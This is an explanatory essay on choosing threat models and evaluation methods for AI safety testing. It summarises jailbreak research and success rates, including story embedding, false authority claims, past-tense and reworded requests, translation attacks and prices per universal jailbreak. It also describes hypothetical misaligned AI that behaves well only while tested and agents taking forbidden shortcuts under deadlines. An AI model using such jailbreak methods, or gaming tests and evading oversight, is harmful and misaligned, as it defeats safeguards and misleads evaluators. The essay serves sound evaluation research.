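# Choosing threat models and evaluation paradigms for AI safety testing

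## What a threat model and an evaluation paradigm are

AI safety testing means examining an AI system for its potential to cause serious harm, usually before the developer releases it and sometimes afterwards. Most of the systems tested are large language models, which write text and code and increasingly carry out tasks on their own using software tools. Developers test their own models, and government institutes and independent laboratories test them too. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the nonprofit research group METR, lists twelve companies that have published policies committing them to such tests, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

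Anyone who designs an AI safety test chooses a threat model and an evaluation paradigm, often without writing either down. A threat model is a statement of who or what could cause which harm, by what route, and with what access, skill and resources. An evaluation paradigm is a general way of producing evidence about safety, such as a fixed set of questions or an experiment with human participants.

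### The parts of a threat model

A threat model can start with an actor and a goal, but it must also show how the AI model could contribute to harm. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, advises developers to list all the tasks an actor would need to complete to cause the harm and mark those where the model would help. Many of these tasks usually don't involve the model. Someone who wants to spread a pathogen still needs materials, a laboratory and a means of distribution, and controls on those may matter more than the model's knowledge. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, therefore defines a dangerous capability as a skill that materially weakens a constraint on a credible route to harm, which a high test score alone does not establish.

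*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) divides an attacker's skill and resources into six attributes: skill with AI systems, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The first two are separate because many people have one without the other. Zhang grades each attribute. The money scale runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and its lower steps are based on what attackers have spent. Of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all fell below the scale's $50,000 threshold. The Aum Shinrikyo cult's sarin programme, by contrast, cost about $69 million in 2026 dollars. Zhang admits that the top of the scale is less well supported because few such cases exist.

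Grading the attributes separately is useful because real actors are strong in some and weak in others. One of Zhang's invented profiles is a radicalised graduate microbiologist who works alone, with access to a university laboratory but little money or experience of AI. Another is a five-person criminal group that handles AI tools well and has funds and rented infrastructure, but knows little about its targets. Both would count as "moderately capable", but the microbiologist already has the knowledge and would gain most from help with planning and logistics, while the criminals would gain most from the knowledge. Quizzing a model on dangerous facts is therefore a reasonable test of how much it would help the criminals, but a poor test of how much it would help the microbiologist.

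Few developers' policies reach this level of detail. Zhang found that the AI start-up Magic had described the threat actor as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Other companies wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced". Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no actor in the two areas Zhang covered, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

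An actor's access to a model determines which safeguards they face. A person who uses the model through a chat account or the developer's programming interface (API) faces the full set: refusals trained into the model, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring that can lead to the account being closed. Someone who has downloaded the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, faces only the refusals and can remove those with further training.

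A threat model also covers the size of the harm, and analysts often start there. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), an industry guideline from the Frontier Model Forum, says that threat modelling typically starts with the worst outcomes, which companies can identify from past disasters such as the NotPetya malware. It also has companies state their assumptions about attackers' tools, skills and resources. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives a formula for expected harm that multiplies five quantities: how far a given kind of release exposes the model, how much extra attack volume AI makes possible, how many opportunities existed anyway, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the harm per success. A model that doubles an attack's success rate therefore adds very little expected harm if almost nobody wants to carry out that attack.

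### When the model itself is the danger

The actor in this list can be an AI model, because a model that acts through software tools can do damage that nobody asked for. People often assume the actor is a person. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's definition of threat modelling, which covers only how "threat actors" could use AI to cause a catastrophe.

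*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) specifies the same parts for an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by calling tools. The agent is the actor, and its goal is to finish its task. *PropensityBench* assumes no malice. The danger arises when a deadline or a shortage makes a forbidden shortcut look like the quickest way to finish. The agent's access is the set of tools it can call, some of them harmful. *PropensityBench* simulates the dangerous tools and assumes the agent can use them competently, so the outcome depends on the agent's choices and hardly at all on its ability.

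Leaving out a route to harm can undermine a safety argument. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) claiming that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue its own aims. The argument rested on the theory that a model running inside the company could do severe harm only if it understood its own situation and could act by stealth. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives the outside reviewers' own list of routes, which includes plain unreliability and staff relying on AI so heavily that the company's defences decay, neither of which a test for stealth would detect.

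### One model, two threat models

Suppose a developer has a new model that is good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and wants to know whether it would help criminals break into company networks.

The first example is a novice with a chat account, no security training, less than $1,000, and a few weeks of spare time. A sensible plan tests the whole product, including its safeguards, in two ways. Testers with only a chat window try jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with a request its safeguards are meant to block. Separately, one group of novices attempts a simulated intrusion with the model's help, while another group uses only a search engine. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes the same design for biology, where novices work through a simulation of the core steps with and without a model. The results are an attack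 success rate, which is the share of attack goals the testers achieved, and the difference in performance between the two groups of novices. A pass means that the product, with the safeguards it had at the time of testing, gave such novices little useful help. If the pass turns out to be wrong, the developer can still tighten the filters or close accounts.

Suppose now that a skilled group has the model's weights. The group has two dozen people with defined roles, their own servers, a million dollars and half a year. Filters and monitoring are gone, and counting refusals would be pointless. Evaluators have to do what the group would do: retrain the model until it stops refusing, connect it to hacking tools, pay for a lot of computing, and give it problems that professionals find hard. They call this work elicitation, which means trying to bring out the best performance or the worst behaviour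 a model is capable of.

The baseline changes as well. Without this model, the group would still have its own expertise and other capable models with public weights, not just a search engine. NIST, the US standards agency, lists official assessments of two such models from 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The new model matters if it saves the group time and money or lets it do something new. The matrix in *Threat Models*, from the security laboratory Irregular, includes both kinds of gain for specialist criminals: targeted phishing at greater scale, and attacks on hardened targets. A pass here means that even the altered model adds little to what the group could already do. That result also has to hold over time, because nobody can recall published weights, and next year's retraining methods will work on them too.

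Passing the test under one threat model doesn't show that an AI model would pass under the other. The model passed the novice test because of safeguards that the group would remove. Its pass in the group test depended on how much the members already knew, and a model that adds nothing to an expert's knowledge may still help a beginner a great deal. These differences are one reason researchers disagree about whether a single standard threat model could serve every test.

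### From a decision to a test

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of steps that starts with the decision to be made and ends with the test. In its running example, an official has to decide whether to allow an AI system to be deployed, and worries that it would let software developers with no security background attack critical infrastructure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also puts the purpose first.

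1. The decision. Experts will read the results, and the official cares about the next year and one jurisdiction. If that jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, nuclear scenarios drop out.
2. The threat model. The official settles on insiders, developers who work at the infrastructure they might attack.
3. The critical capability, meaning the ability that would make the difference for this actor. Insiders can already program and already know the site, so neither programming nor outside reconnaissance qualifies. Moving from one machine to others inside the network while running malicious code does.
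4. The threshold. The authors set it at code that spreads through the network and causes damage 10% of the time.
5. The evaluation. Someone builds a test of that ability, if possible against the security products that the country's infrastructure really uses.

The 10% is a working assumption that the paper does not derive, and a more cautious official could choose 1%. The paper puts more emphasis on experts agreeing on the threshold before anyone sees a result, because arguments about it are much worse once a model is near it. It also describes what happens when testers start at the wrong end of the chain. Several groups had measured models' hacking ability with problems from CSAW, a public hacking contest. Some of those problems are general computer science puzzles, such as a maze search, and solving them has little to do with the ability to attack a network.

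### The paradigms

The last link in the chain can take quite different forms.

| Paradigm | What evaluators do | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Run a fixed set of test items and score them by a fixed rule | How often does the model show the scored behaviour on these items? |
| Red teaming | Search deliberately, by hand or with programs, for inputs that make the system misbehave | Can an attacker with this skill, access and time get harmful behaviour out of the system? |
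| Model tampering | Change the model's weights or internal activations, for example by further training (fine-tuning), then test it | What could the model do after someone has altered it? |
| Uplift trial | Assign people at random to work with or without the AI system | How much better do people do the task with it than with the tools they would otherwise have? |
| Propensity test | Put the model where it could do harm and record its choices | What does the model tend to do, as opposed to what it is able to do? |
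| Observation of real use | Monitor deployed systems and collect reports of incidents | What do actual users and models do outside the test? |

The table's rows overlap. *PropensityBench*, for example, has the fixed scenarios and fixed scoring rule of a benchmark, but it measures propensity. The terms are also less settled than the table suggests, and "uplift" is the least settled. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the research organisation RAND uses the word for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI institute links it to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no human participants.

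### Odds and the likelihood ratio

Under any paradigm, a result shifts a belief about the system by some amount. The shift is easiest to calculate using odds, the ratio of the chance that something is true to the chance that it is false. Someone who thinks a system has a 20% chance of being unsafe holds odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4.

Suppose a test then produces a clean result, meaning a run with no harmful behaviour. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is safe. If an unsafe system would produce a clean result 45% of the time and a safe one 90% of the time, the ratio is one half. Multiplying the old odds of 1 to 4 that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives new odds of 1 to 8, which is a probability of 1/9, or about 11%.

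After the system passes, there is still an 11% chance that it is unsafe. A ratio of 1 would have left the odds unchanged, however long and expensive the test. We can't judge the system's safety from the 90% figure without also knowing how often an unsafe system would have passed, which is much harder to find out.

That number depends on the threat model. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the measured harm rate of the same model changes with the threat model, the way of eliciting harm, the scoring rule and the sampling. Suppose the clean result above came from testers working through a chat window. For the novice with an account, the fall from 20% to 11% may be justified. For the group that holds the weights, "unsafe" means dangerous once the safeguards are removed, and such a model could be just as likely as a harmless one to pass the chat-window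 test. The ratio would then be close to 1, and the probability that the model is unsafe would stay near 20%.

The effect is starker when the threat comes from the model itself. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a hypothetical misaligned AI, one with aims its developers did not intend, that misbehaves on a random 1% of inputs. Each clean test then multiplies the odds of misalignment by 0.99. If the odds start even, a thousand clean tests bring them below 1 to 20,000. The paper calls this safety case naïve because it treats the AI's behaviour as fixed. An AI that could recognise a test and behave well until it was over would pass all thousand whether or not it was misaligned, so the odds would stay even.

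## Can one standard threat model serve every evaluation?

If a test result means different things under different threat models, one remedy is for everyone to use the same one. The argument for doing so has three steps:

1. A comparison between two attacks, or between two AI models, is fair only if both face the same conditions.
2. Researchers now test under different conditions.
3. So the field should fix one set of conditions and hold everyone to it.

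Step 2 is easy to confirm. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight jailbreak methods on three small models with public weights. On one of them, Vicuna, a method that keeps rewriting the request had a success rate 32 percentage points higher than one that hides the request in a science-fiction story. The paper then limited each method to five responses per request, which cut the rewriting method from five separate searches to one, and its success rate was 50 points lower than the story method's. Someone who knows only the methods' names and success rates can't tell which of these setups was used. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies, lists other things that vary between papers while the attack's name stays the same, including the helper model that writes the prompts, the number of queries, and the judge (the person,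 rule or model that decides whether a response counts as harmful).

Step 3 doesn't follow, though. Each comparison needs shared conditions, but those conditions can vary from one comparison to another. Two chess players need the same time on the clock, but fast and slow games have separate ratings.

Testing attacks under equal conditions also doesn't define a threat model. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to turn 30 published jailbreaks into code that runs in a single framework. Their success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. It then ran all 30 against ten models with the same requests and the same judge. This makes the attacks comparable without specifying who the attacker is or what resources they have, so the need for comparable results isn't enough to justify a standard threat model.

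### The case for simpler objectives

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) draws its case for a standard threat model from the history of image recognition. Small changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it. Most researchers who studied this adopted a simple threat model in which the attacker may change the picture only by a small amount, measured by a fixed mathematical distance. Real attackers don't follow this rule, but sharing it let anyone re-test anyone else's defence. This helped researchers discover that they had overestimated their defences, as later studies broke more than 50 that had been published at leading conferences.

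A standard threat model is harder to define for language models. An attacker can type anything, and success depends on a judge's opinion about harm. Many of the models people care about are available only through an API, and developers change them without notice. Schwinn and colleagues mention a 2023 attack that worked on the largest commercial models and soon stopped working on some of them. Outsiders still can't tell whether the developers made those models more robust or only blocked that attack.

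Schwinn and colleagues propose studying smaller problems with answers that a program can check. One is whether an attack can make a model print a slur. In another, researchers train a model to keep a key secret unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger, then test whether an attack can extract the key. They know in advance that a solution exists, so an attack that fails is weak. They want academics to do this work on open models, with public leaderboards.

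That argument supports a standard for people who build attacks and defences. It gives little reason to use one when deciding whether to release a product, and Schwinn and colleagues don't claim that it does. They propose simple tests as a complement to realistic ones, and they provide some of the best evidence against relying on simple tests alone. Image defences that withstood small pixel changes failed when someone changed the colours or the weather in the image. Later, people found that putting a harmful request into the past tense got it past most of the leading language models of the time, a weakness that automated attacks had missed.

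### Limiting attackers to plausible text

Some jailbreaks end in gibberish found by automated search, while others are readable English. Readability could matter in practice because a provider can filter out gibberish, but papers have often compared readable attacks with attacks that never had to be readable. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) requires every attack to use plausible text.

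Their tool is an N-gram model, which predicts text from short runs of words. They used runs of two. In a trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) from web pages, books, Reddit and computer code, they counted how often each token follows each other token. The probability of a token, given the one before it, is the count of the pair divided by the count of the first token:

P(w₂ | w₁) = C(w₁, w₂) / C(w₁)

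They also add one to every pair's count, so that a pair missing from the data is treated as very unlikely instead of impossible. Perplexity uses these probabilities to measure how surprising a passage is. It is the geometric mean of 1/P over the passage, so if every token had a 1 in 100 chance of following the one before it, the perplexity would be 100. The filter slides a window of eight tokens along the prompt and rejects the prompt if any window's perplexity reaches 38,276. Boreiko and colleagues chose that threshold so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass.

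The rest of the threat model describes someone using a chat service. The attacker sends one message and can't remove the developer's system prompt or write the start of the model's reply. The attacker may also access the model's internals, though only one of the five attacks tested needs this. The evaluation also records how much compute each attack uses.

When they applied the filter to the attacks as published, the success of the two gibberish attacks fell to almost zero, while the readable attacks lost little. The ranking had flipped. They then rebuilt all five attacks to search only among prompts that would pass. These are the average success rates on 300 harmful requests, across ten open-weight models from 2023 and 2024:

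| Attack | Without the filter | Rebuilt to pass the filter |
|---|---|---|
| PRS: random search for an ending | 89% | 82% |
| GCG: search guided by the model's internals | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN: evolves a readable opening | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR: a second model rewrites the request | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST: builds a readable ending | 10% | 10% |

The old ranking came back, with the attacks designed from the start to be readable still far behind random search. Equal conditions can therefore produce an unfair comparison. Applying the same filter to all the published attacks would have ranked the wrong ones first, because only some were designed with such a filter in mind. Anyone who adopts a standard threat model has to redesign each attack to suit it, which takes skill. The team's own first attempts to adapt random search were weak, and they settled on a better version after talking to its inventors.

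A model's measured safety also depends on the filter's threshold. The rebuilt random search succeeded on 63% of requests to Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023. With a stricter filter that passes only 95% of ordinary text, the same attack succeeded on roughly 25% at most, but a provider using that setting would reject one ordinary message in twenty.

Earlier filters used a language model's own perplexity instead of word counts. Boreiko and colleagues also tested this kind of filter on Llama 2 7B. Random search succeeded equally often against both filters, on 62% of a smaller set of requests, but needed more than four times as much computing against the perplexity filter. An evaluator with a small budget would have stopped early and rated the model as safer. Another advantage of word counts is that they are the same whichever model is under attack.

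### The price of breaking a model

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested the flagship models of four companies against one standard attacker. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report, describes the attacker's 67 techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and internet forums. Of these, 23 embed the harmful request, for example in a story or a document to complete, and 21 add something to make the model more compliant, such as a false claim of authority. Another 17 disguise the text, and 6 are scripted follow-up messages. The techniques combine into more than 100 million different attacks. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

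The attacker has 360 goals, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests for information that is harmful in itself, and specialists reviewed these. The other half openly state a harmful purpose. A combination counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 54 of the 72 goals (75%) in an area. To save money, the team first tried every combination on eight goals per area, then tried those that worked on at least half of them on 24 goals. It tested the combinations that passed this second round on all 72.

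| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The $58 and $278 figures are the team's spending on attacks against the model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for someone who tries one combination at a time on eight requests, checks the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops at the first that still works. Outside biology, this attacker would spend between $102 and $206 on Grok 4.5, depending on the area, and between $307 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

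In FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), $58 is the average price of a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that is universal in at least one area. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, so the announcement overstates the result when it says that $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every area.

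The judge may partly explain the biology result. It combines three automated checks: whether the response complies, whether it is relevant, and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. On 600 responses labelled by people, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. In biology it missed a third of the real jailbreaks. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fall short of the 75% bar. Jailbreaks can still clear the bar, since expert-guided search had found ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3, but the biology column probably understates the risk.

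The figures above $14,000 are statistical lower bounds. If 1,000 random tries produce no success, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 combinations work. Out of 100 million combinations, up to about 300,000 could still work. The bound implies that random search would probably be expensive, but an attacker with a good hunch wouldn't search at random.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls this a low-effort attacker, and some of what it leaves out would change the results. The biggest omission is dynamic attacks, which adjust to the model's responses. Timm and colleagues excluded them because running them across so many combinations and goals would cost too much. They note that these attacks can work especially well against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to level off. Leaving them out therefore overstates robustness most for the two models at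 the top of the leaderboard.

The attacker also only exchanges text with the model and never has it use tools. The evaluation excludes attackers who hold a model's weights, since all four models are closed. The judge checks whether an answer is specific and harmful, but not whether it is correct or would help anyone carry out an attack. The prices cover only the model's usage fees for someone who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and exclude the cost of building the toolkit or replacing accounts that the developer closes.

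FAR.AI's claims about its attacker stay within this limit. Alongside the leaderboard, it published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, under which no known or easily discovered attack of this fixed kind should reliably get a model to help with weapons or cyberattacks. A model that falls short is open to attacks that competitors already block, and it would also fail against stronger attackers, since they can do whatever a weaker one can. A model that meets the standard may still be insecure against those stronger attackers. One threat model could serve as this kind of minimum for nearly every evaluation of a hosted model's safeguards.

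### What a fixed threat model can't see

A minimum standard covers only the harms and attackers it lists. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the population a threat model is written for and the population that ends up using the system. Benchmark writers choose the harms, attacks and settings they know, and most of them work in English under American or British law. An automated red-teaming program can search their list far more thoroughly than a person could, but it can't detect that an entry is missing. Gaikwad therefore rejects the inference that human red-teamers are dispensable because automated red teaming finds more problems on benchmarks.

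Other fields have made the same mistake with tests that were sound within their scope. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by their mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson examined fraud against cash machines and found that almost all of it came from sloppy implementation and human procedure rather than broken mathematics. In a more recent case, manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, the finger clips that measure blood oxygen, mostly on light-skinned people, and the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones.

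The perplexity filter has a gap like this. Its 99.9% pass rate is for mostly English text. When Boreiko and colleagues translated their 300 harmful requests, the filter rejected 29% of them in German, 38% in French and 69% in Finnish, against 0.3% in the original English. A test under this threat model would record most plain Finnish requests as failed attacks, whatever the model would have answered. (In Korean and Chinese, the filter rejected none.)

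In an experiment small enough to run on a student's laptop, Gaikwad also gave Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 Meta model, 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English benchmark. The model received each request in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A small classifier, Llama Guard 3 1B, flagged none of the 75 English answers as unsafe, but flagged 35 of the 375 others (9.3%), with between five and eight in each language. If language made no difference, the chance of a result this lopsided would be about 1 in 770, according to a standard test.

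That number makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 375 prompts are 75 requests repeated five times, which violates the test's assumption that they are independent. About two-thirds of the flagged answers came from just 25 of the requests. Nobody checked the labels, and Gaikwad acknowledges that no Yoruba speaker has read the six answers behind the most striking rate, 24% for Yoruba on those 25 requests. A classifier that wrongly flagged 9% of answers in other languages and none in English would produce the whole result by itself.

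Automated judges can greatly overstate the success rate on translated requests. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into four languages for which models have little training data, then translated the answers back. The success rate was 96.0% under a rule that counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, 62.7% under a trained classifier, and 2.7% under a language model that also considered whether the answer was specific and convincing. When the team read 50 final answers from one of the models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Gaikwad used a different classifier on different languages, so these errors may not carry over. Gaikwad also argues that machine translation creates a bias in the other direction because it strips out slang and local references, so real users might get more harmful answers than the experiment did. Without native speakers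 to read the answers, we can't tell which effect is larger.

The experiment also has a more basic limit: because it translates an English list of harms, it can show that a known harm gets through in Bengali but can't find harms that the list's writers never thought of. Gaikwad's larger claim is about those unforeseen harms. Other work that Gaikwad cites comes closer to addressing them, such as UbuntuGuard, a benchmark built on questions from 155 African experts in various fields, which found that English-centred benchmarks overstate how safe models are in other languages. FAR.AI's toolkit includes translation, but only to disguise requests from a fixed list.

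Defenders of fixed benchmarks can reply that patching closes such gaps. A developer releases a model, users run into harms that nobody had tested for, and the developer fixes them and extends the tests. Gaikwad accepts that patching helps, and points out that 9.3% is far below the 79% jailbreak rate that a 2023 study found for translation attacks on GPT-4. That comparison proves little, since the two numbers come from different models tested under different conditions.

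Gaikwad's answer to the reply is better. Developers can patch only what somebody reports, and incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so developers may never hear about harms to people whom that news rarely covers. And when a model's weights are public, as in the experiment, a patch doesn't reach the copies that people already have.

Gaikwad describes findings that would refute the thesis. One is that an automated attacker working from an English-centred list uncovers harms specific to other cultures as often as evaluators from those cultures do. Another is that incident reporting picks up harms in other languages as quickly as harms in English.

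Every threat model leaves something out, including one that an evaluator writes for a single product. When evaluators use different threat models, one of them may catch what the others overlooked. If they all used the same one, they would all miss the same harms, and their agreement would look like confirmation of their results.

### Standard descriptions, free choice

A middle position is to standardise how evaluators describe their threat models but let them choose different ones. Zhang defends this position, arguing that two laboratories can seem to measure the same risk while assuming different attackers. A common format would make the disagreement visible without settling it. As a warning, Zhang cites finance, where six agencies rate companies on their environmental and social records. Their ratings correlate at between 0.38 and 0.71, partly because each agency chose its own attributes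 to rate.

Under Zhang's proposal, developers would publish a profile of the attacker in their safety policies, covering all six attributes from skill with AI to time. Each model's test report would explain how the tests matched that profile. An outside body would audit both and keep a public registry. Economists already register their trial plans in this way. Because developers would have to name the attacker before seeing the results, they couldn't later pick the one who makes the model look safest.

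The profile is useful only if it determines settings in the test. Zhang asks, for instance, whether five or a hundred attempts at a task better reflect an attacker's time and money. Cybersecurity has a standard language for sharing information about attackers, STIX, with fixed terms for an attacker's type and role and seven levels of sophistication. But a tester can't work out from a term like "advanced" how many attempts to allow.

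A machine-readable specification could hold the settings as well. Hong and colleagues come close to this by recording the model, attack, defence, sample of requests and judge for every result, along with the settings and the model's full output. Their public dataset holds 166,200 such records for harmful requests, so anyone can pick out the results that match or rescore the saved outputs with a different judge. The detail matters because they found that one category of attacks could lose its lead over another when they left out a single method. Still, these records describe what the testers did, not whether those steps resemble a novice with $1,000 or a criminal group with $1 million. To cover that, the specification would also need Zhang's profile.

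Standard descriptions have two weaknesses. First, a form helps a developer notice an omission only if it has a field for the missing information. Zhang's six attributes don't include the attacker's language or country, so a developer could complete the form perfectly and never notice the gap that worries Gaikwad. Gaikwad's suggestion that every benchmark should declare which languages, jurisdictions and settings it covers would fix this. Second, the form doesn't fit an AI agent that takes a forbidden shortcut to meet a deadline, as in *PropensityBench*, because money and organisation are the wrong things to ask about in that case.

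Describing threat models also fails to make results comparable. Zhang's grades allow 12,500 different profiles (five attributes with five grades each and one with four), so two laboratories that fill in the form honestly and independently will seldom produce the same profile. Readers will then know they can't compare the results, which is better than comparing them by mistake, but they still won't know which model is safer.

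### A few standard attackers

A small set of standard profiles might get most of the benefit of both approaches. RAND's work on protecting model weights from theft, which Zhang describes, is a precedent. It sorts attackers into five tiers, from amateurs up to the top-priority operations of the most capable state institutions. The second tier is one person who is good at information security and has a few weeks and up to $10,000. With five options instead of 12,500, laboratories would often test against the same attacker.

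However, ranking attackers only by strength hides differences in the help they need from an AI model. Zhang's lone microbiologist and five-person criminal group would both rank somewhere in the middle, though they need opposite kinds of help. A standard set should therefore include attackers who differ in what they lack as well as in strength.

FAR.AI's results give some idea of how much comparability a small set would keep, because the team in effect tested two attackers: one who combines techniques at random and one with an expert's judgement. On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, against 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2% and 46%. Yet Grok was easier to break for both attackers, and the two models' weak spots stayed the same. Across the ten pairings of these models with the five areas, the rank correlation between the two attackers'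 success rates was 0.93. Either attacker would therefore be enough to tell which of the two products is easier to break, but anyone reporting how easy it is has to specify the attacker.

This agreement is encouraging but narrow. Both attackers drew on the same 67 techniques, and neither could rank the two strongest models, which tied at zero. Attackers with different kinds of access would probably rank the models differently. Timm and colleagues credit the strongest results to layers of protection that took more than a year to develop, so their ranking is of little use for predicting how models would fare against attackers who have the weights and can run them without the filters. If the field can support only four or five standard attackers, it should cover different levels of access first and different levels of skill second.

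Each laboratory could then test against one or two of the standard attackers, so that others can compare the results, and against one it has written for the decision at hand. In the second test, evaluators who know a particular country, language or industry can look for what the standard set leaves out, and their findings could go into the next version of the set.

Any standard threat model will need revising, because developers will learn to block the attacks in the current version. FAR.AI plans to revise its standard as attacks and defences change. It tested Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 with the same toolkit and found that the newer model blocked the biology jailbreaks but did no better in the other four areas. Making such comparisons across a revision will require testing a few older models under the new rules, which is possible for closed models only if the developer keeps them available.

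## Fixed benchmarks and what a clean result shows

A fixed benchmark gives every model the same items and applies the same scoring rule. It also takes little work to run, because one program sends the items to a model and another scores the answers. Anyone can repeat the run on next year's model and compare the scores. *AILuminate* (2025) describes a large benchmark from the industry nonprofit MLCommons, with 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards, such as violent crime and hate. Several language models jointly decide whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules, and the tested system gets a grade from Poor to Excellent. MLCommons keeps the graded prompts secret so that developers can't train on them, and offers a separate set for practice.

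### The attacker in a benchmark

MLCommons discloses a threat model with two kinds of user. Half the prompts represent a naive user who asks directly for something harmful, and half represent someone who knows a few simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Each conversation is a single prompt and reply, and neither user is an expert who adjusts an attack to the model's answers.

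Evaluators often make similar assumptions without stating them. AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the most widely used benchmarks, contain 520 and 400 harmful requests. Sending these to a model as written tests it against an attacker who gives up after one refusal. This attacker also tends to reveal their harmful intent. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that the requests rely heavily on incriminating phrases such as "without getting caught", and safety training teaches models to refuse requests containing such phrases.

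To see how much the phrases mattered, they had a language model reword the requests to remove them but keep the harmful aim. Across ten models, the average attack success rate rose from 4% to 88% on AdvBench and from 11% to 79% on HarmBench. The exact size of the rise is uncertain, because the rewording sometimes changed a request's setting and a language model judged whether the answers would still be of practical use. But a rise this large means that the low scores depended more on the original wording than on the harm requested. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that a model may refuse a single request but comply when someone words it differently.

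### What zero failures establishes

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a proportion p of some kind of request, and a benchmark contains n requests drawn independently from that kind. The model passes one item with probability 1 − p, two items with probability (1 − p)², and all of them with probability

P(clean result) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the model fails once in 1,000 requests and the benchmark has 520 items, this is 0.999 multiplied by itself 520 times, or 0.594. The test would come back clean 59% of the time. Kaur calls this the probability of false certification and calculates it for a range of harm rates and benchmark sizes:

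| True harm rate | Clean in 520 items | Clean in 2,100 items | Clean in 10,000 items | Clean in 100,000 items | Items needed to hold false certification below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 299,572 |

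The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items. A set of that size is ample for detecting a harm that occurs once in 100 requests, but it would usually miss one that occurs once in 10,000.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the harm rate after a clean result. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n when n is large. For 520 items the bound is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. This is what "95% confidence" means here. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.57%, which would also depend on what we believed before the test.

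A bound of 0.57% can allow a lot of harm. If people sent the model a million requests of this kind, it could give harmful answers to 5,700 of them and still be consistent with the test result.

Grades can hide the same uncertainty. An Excellent from MLCommons requires that no more than 0.1% of answers break the rules, which allows at most one violation in the 1,000 answers for a single hazard. A system whose true violation rate is three times that limit would still get the grade about one time in five.

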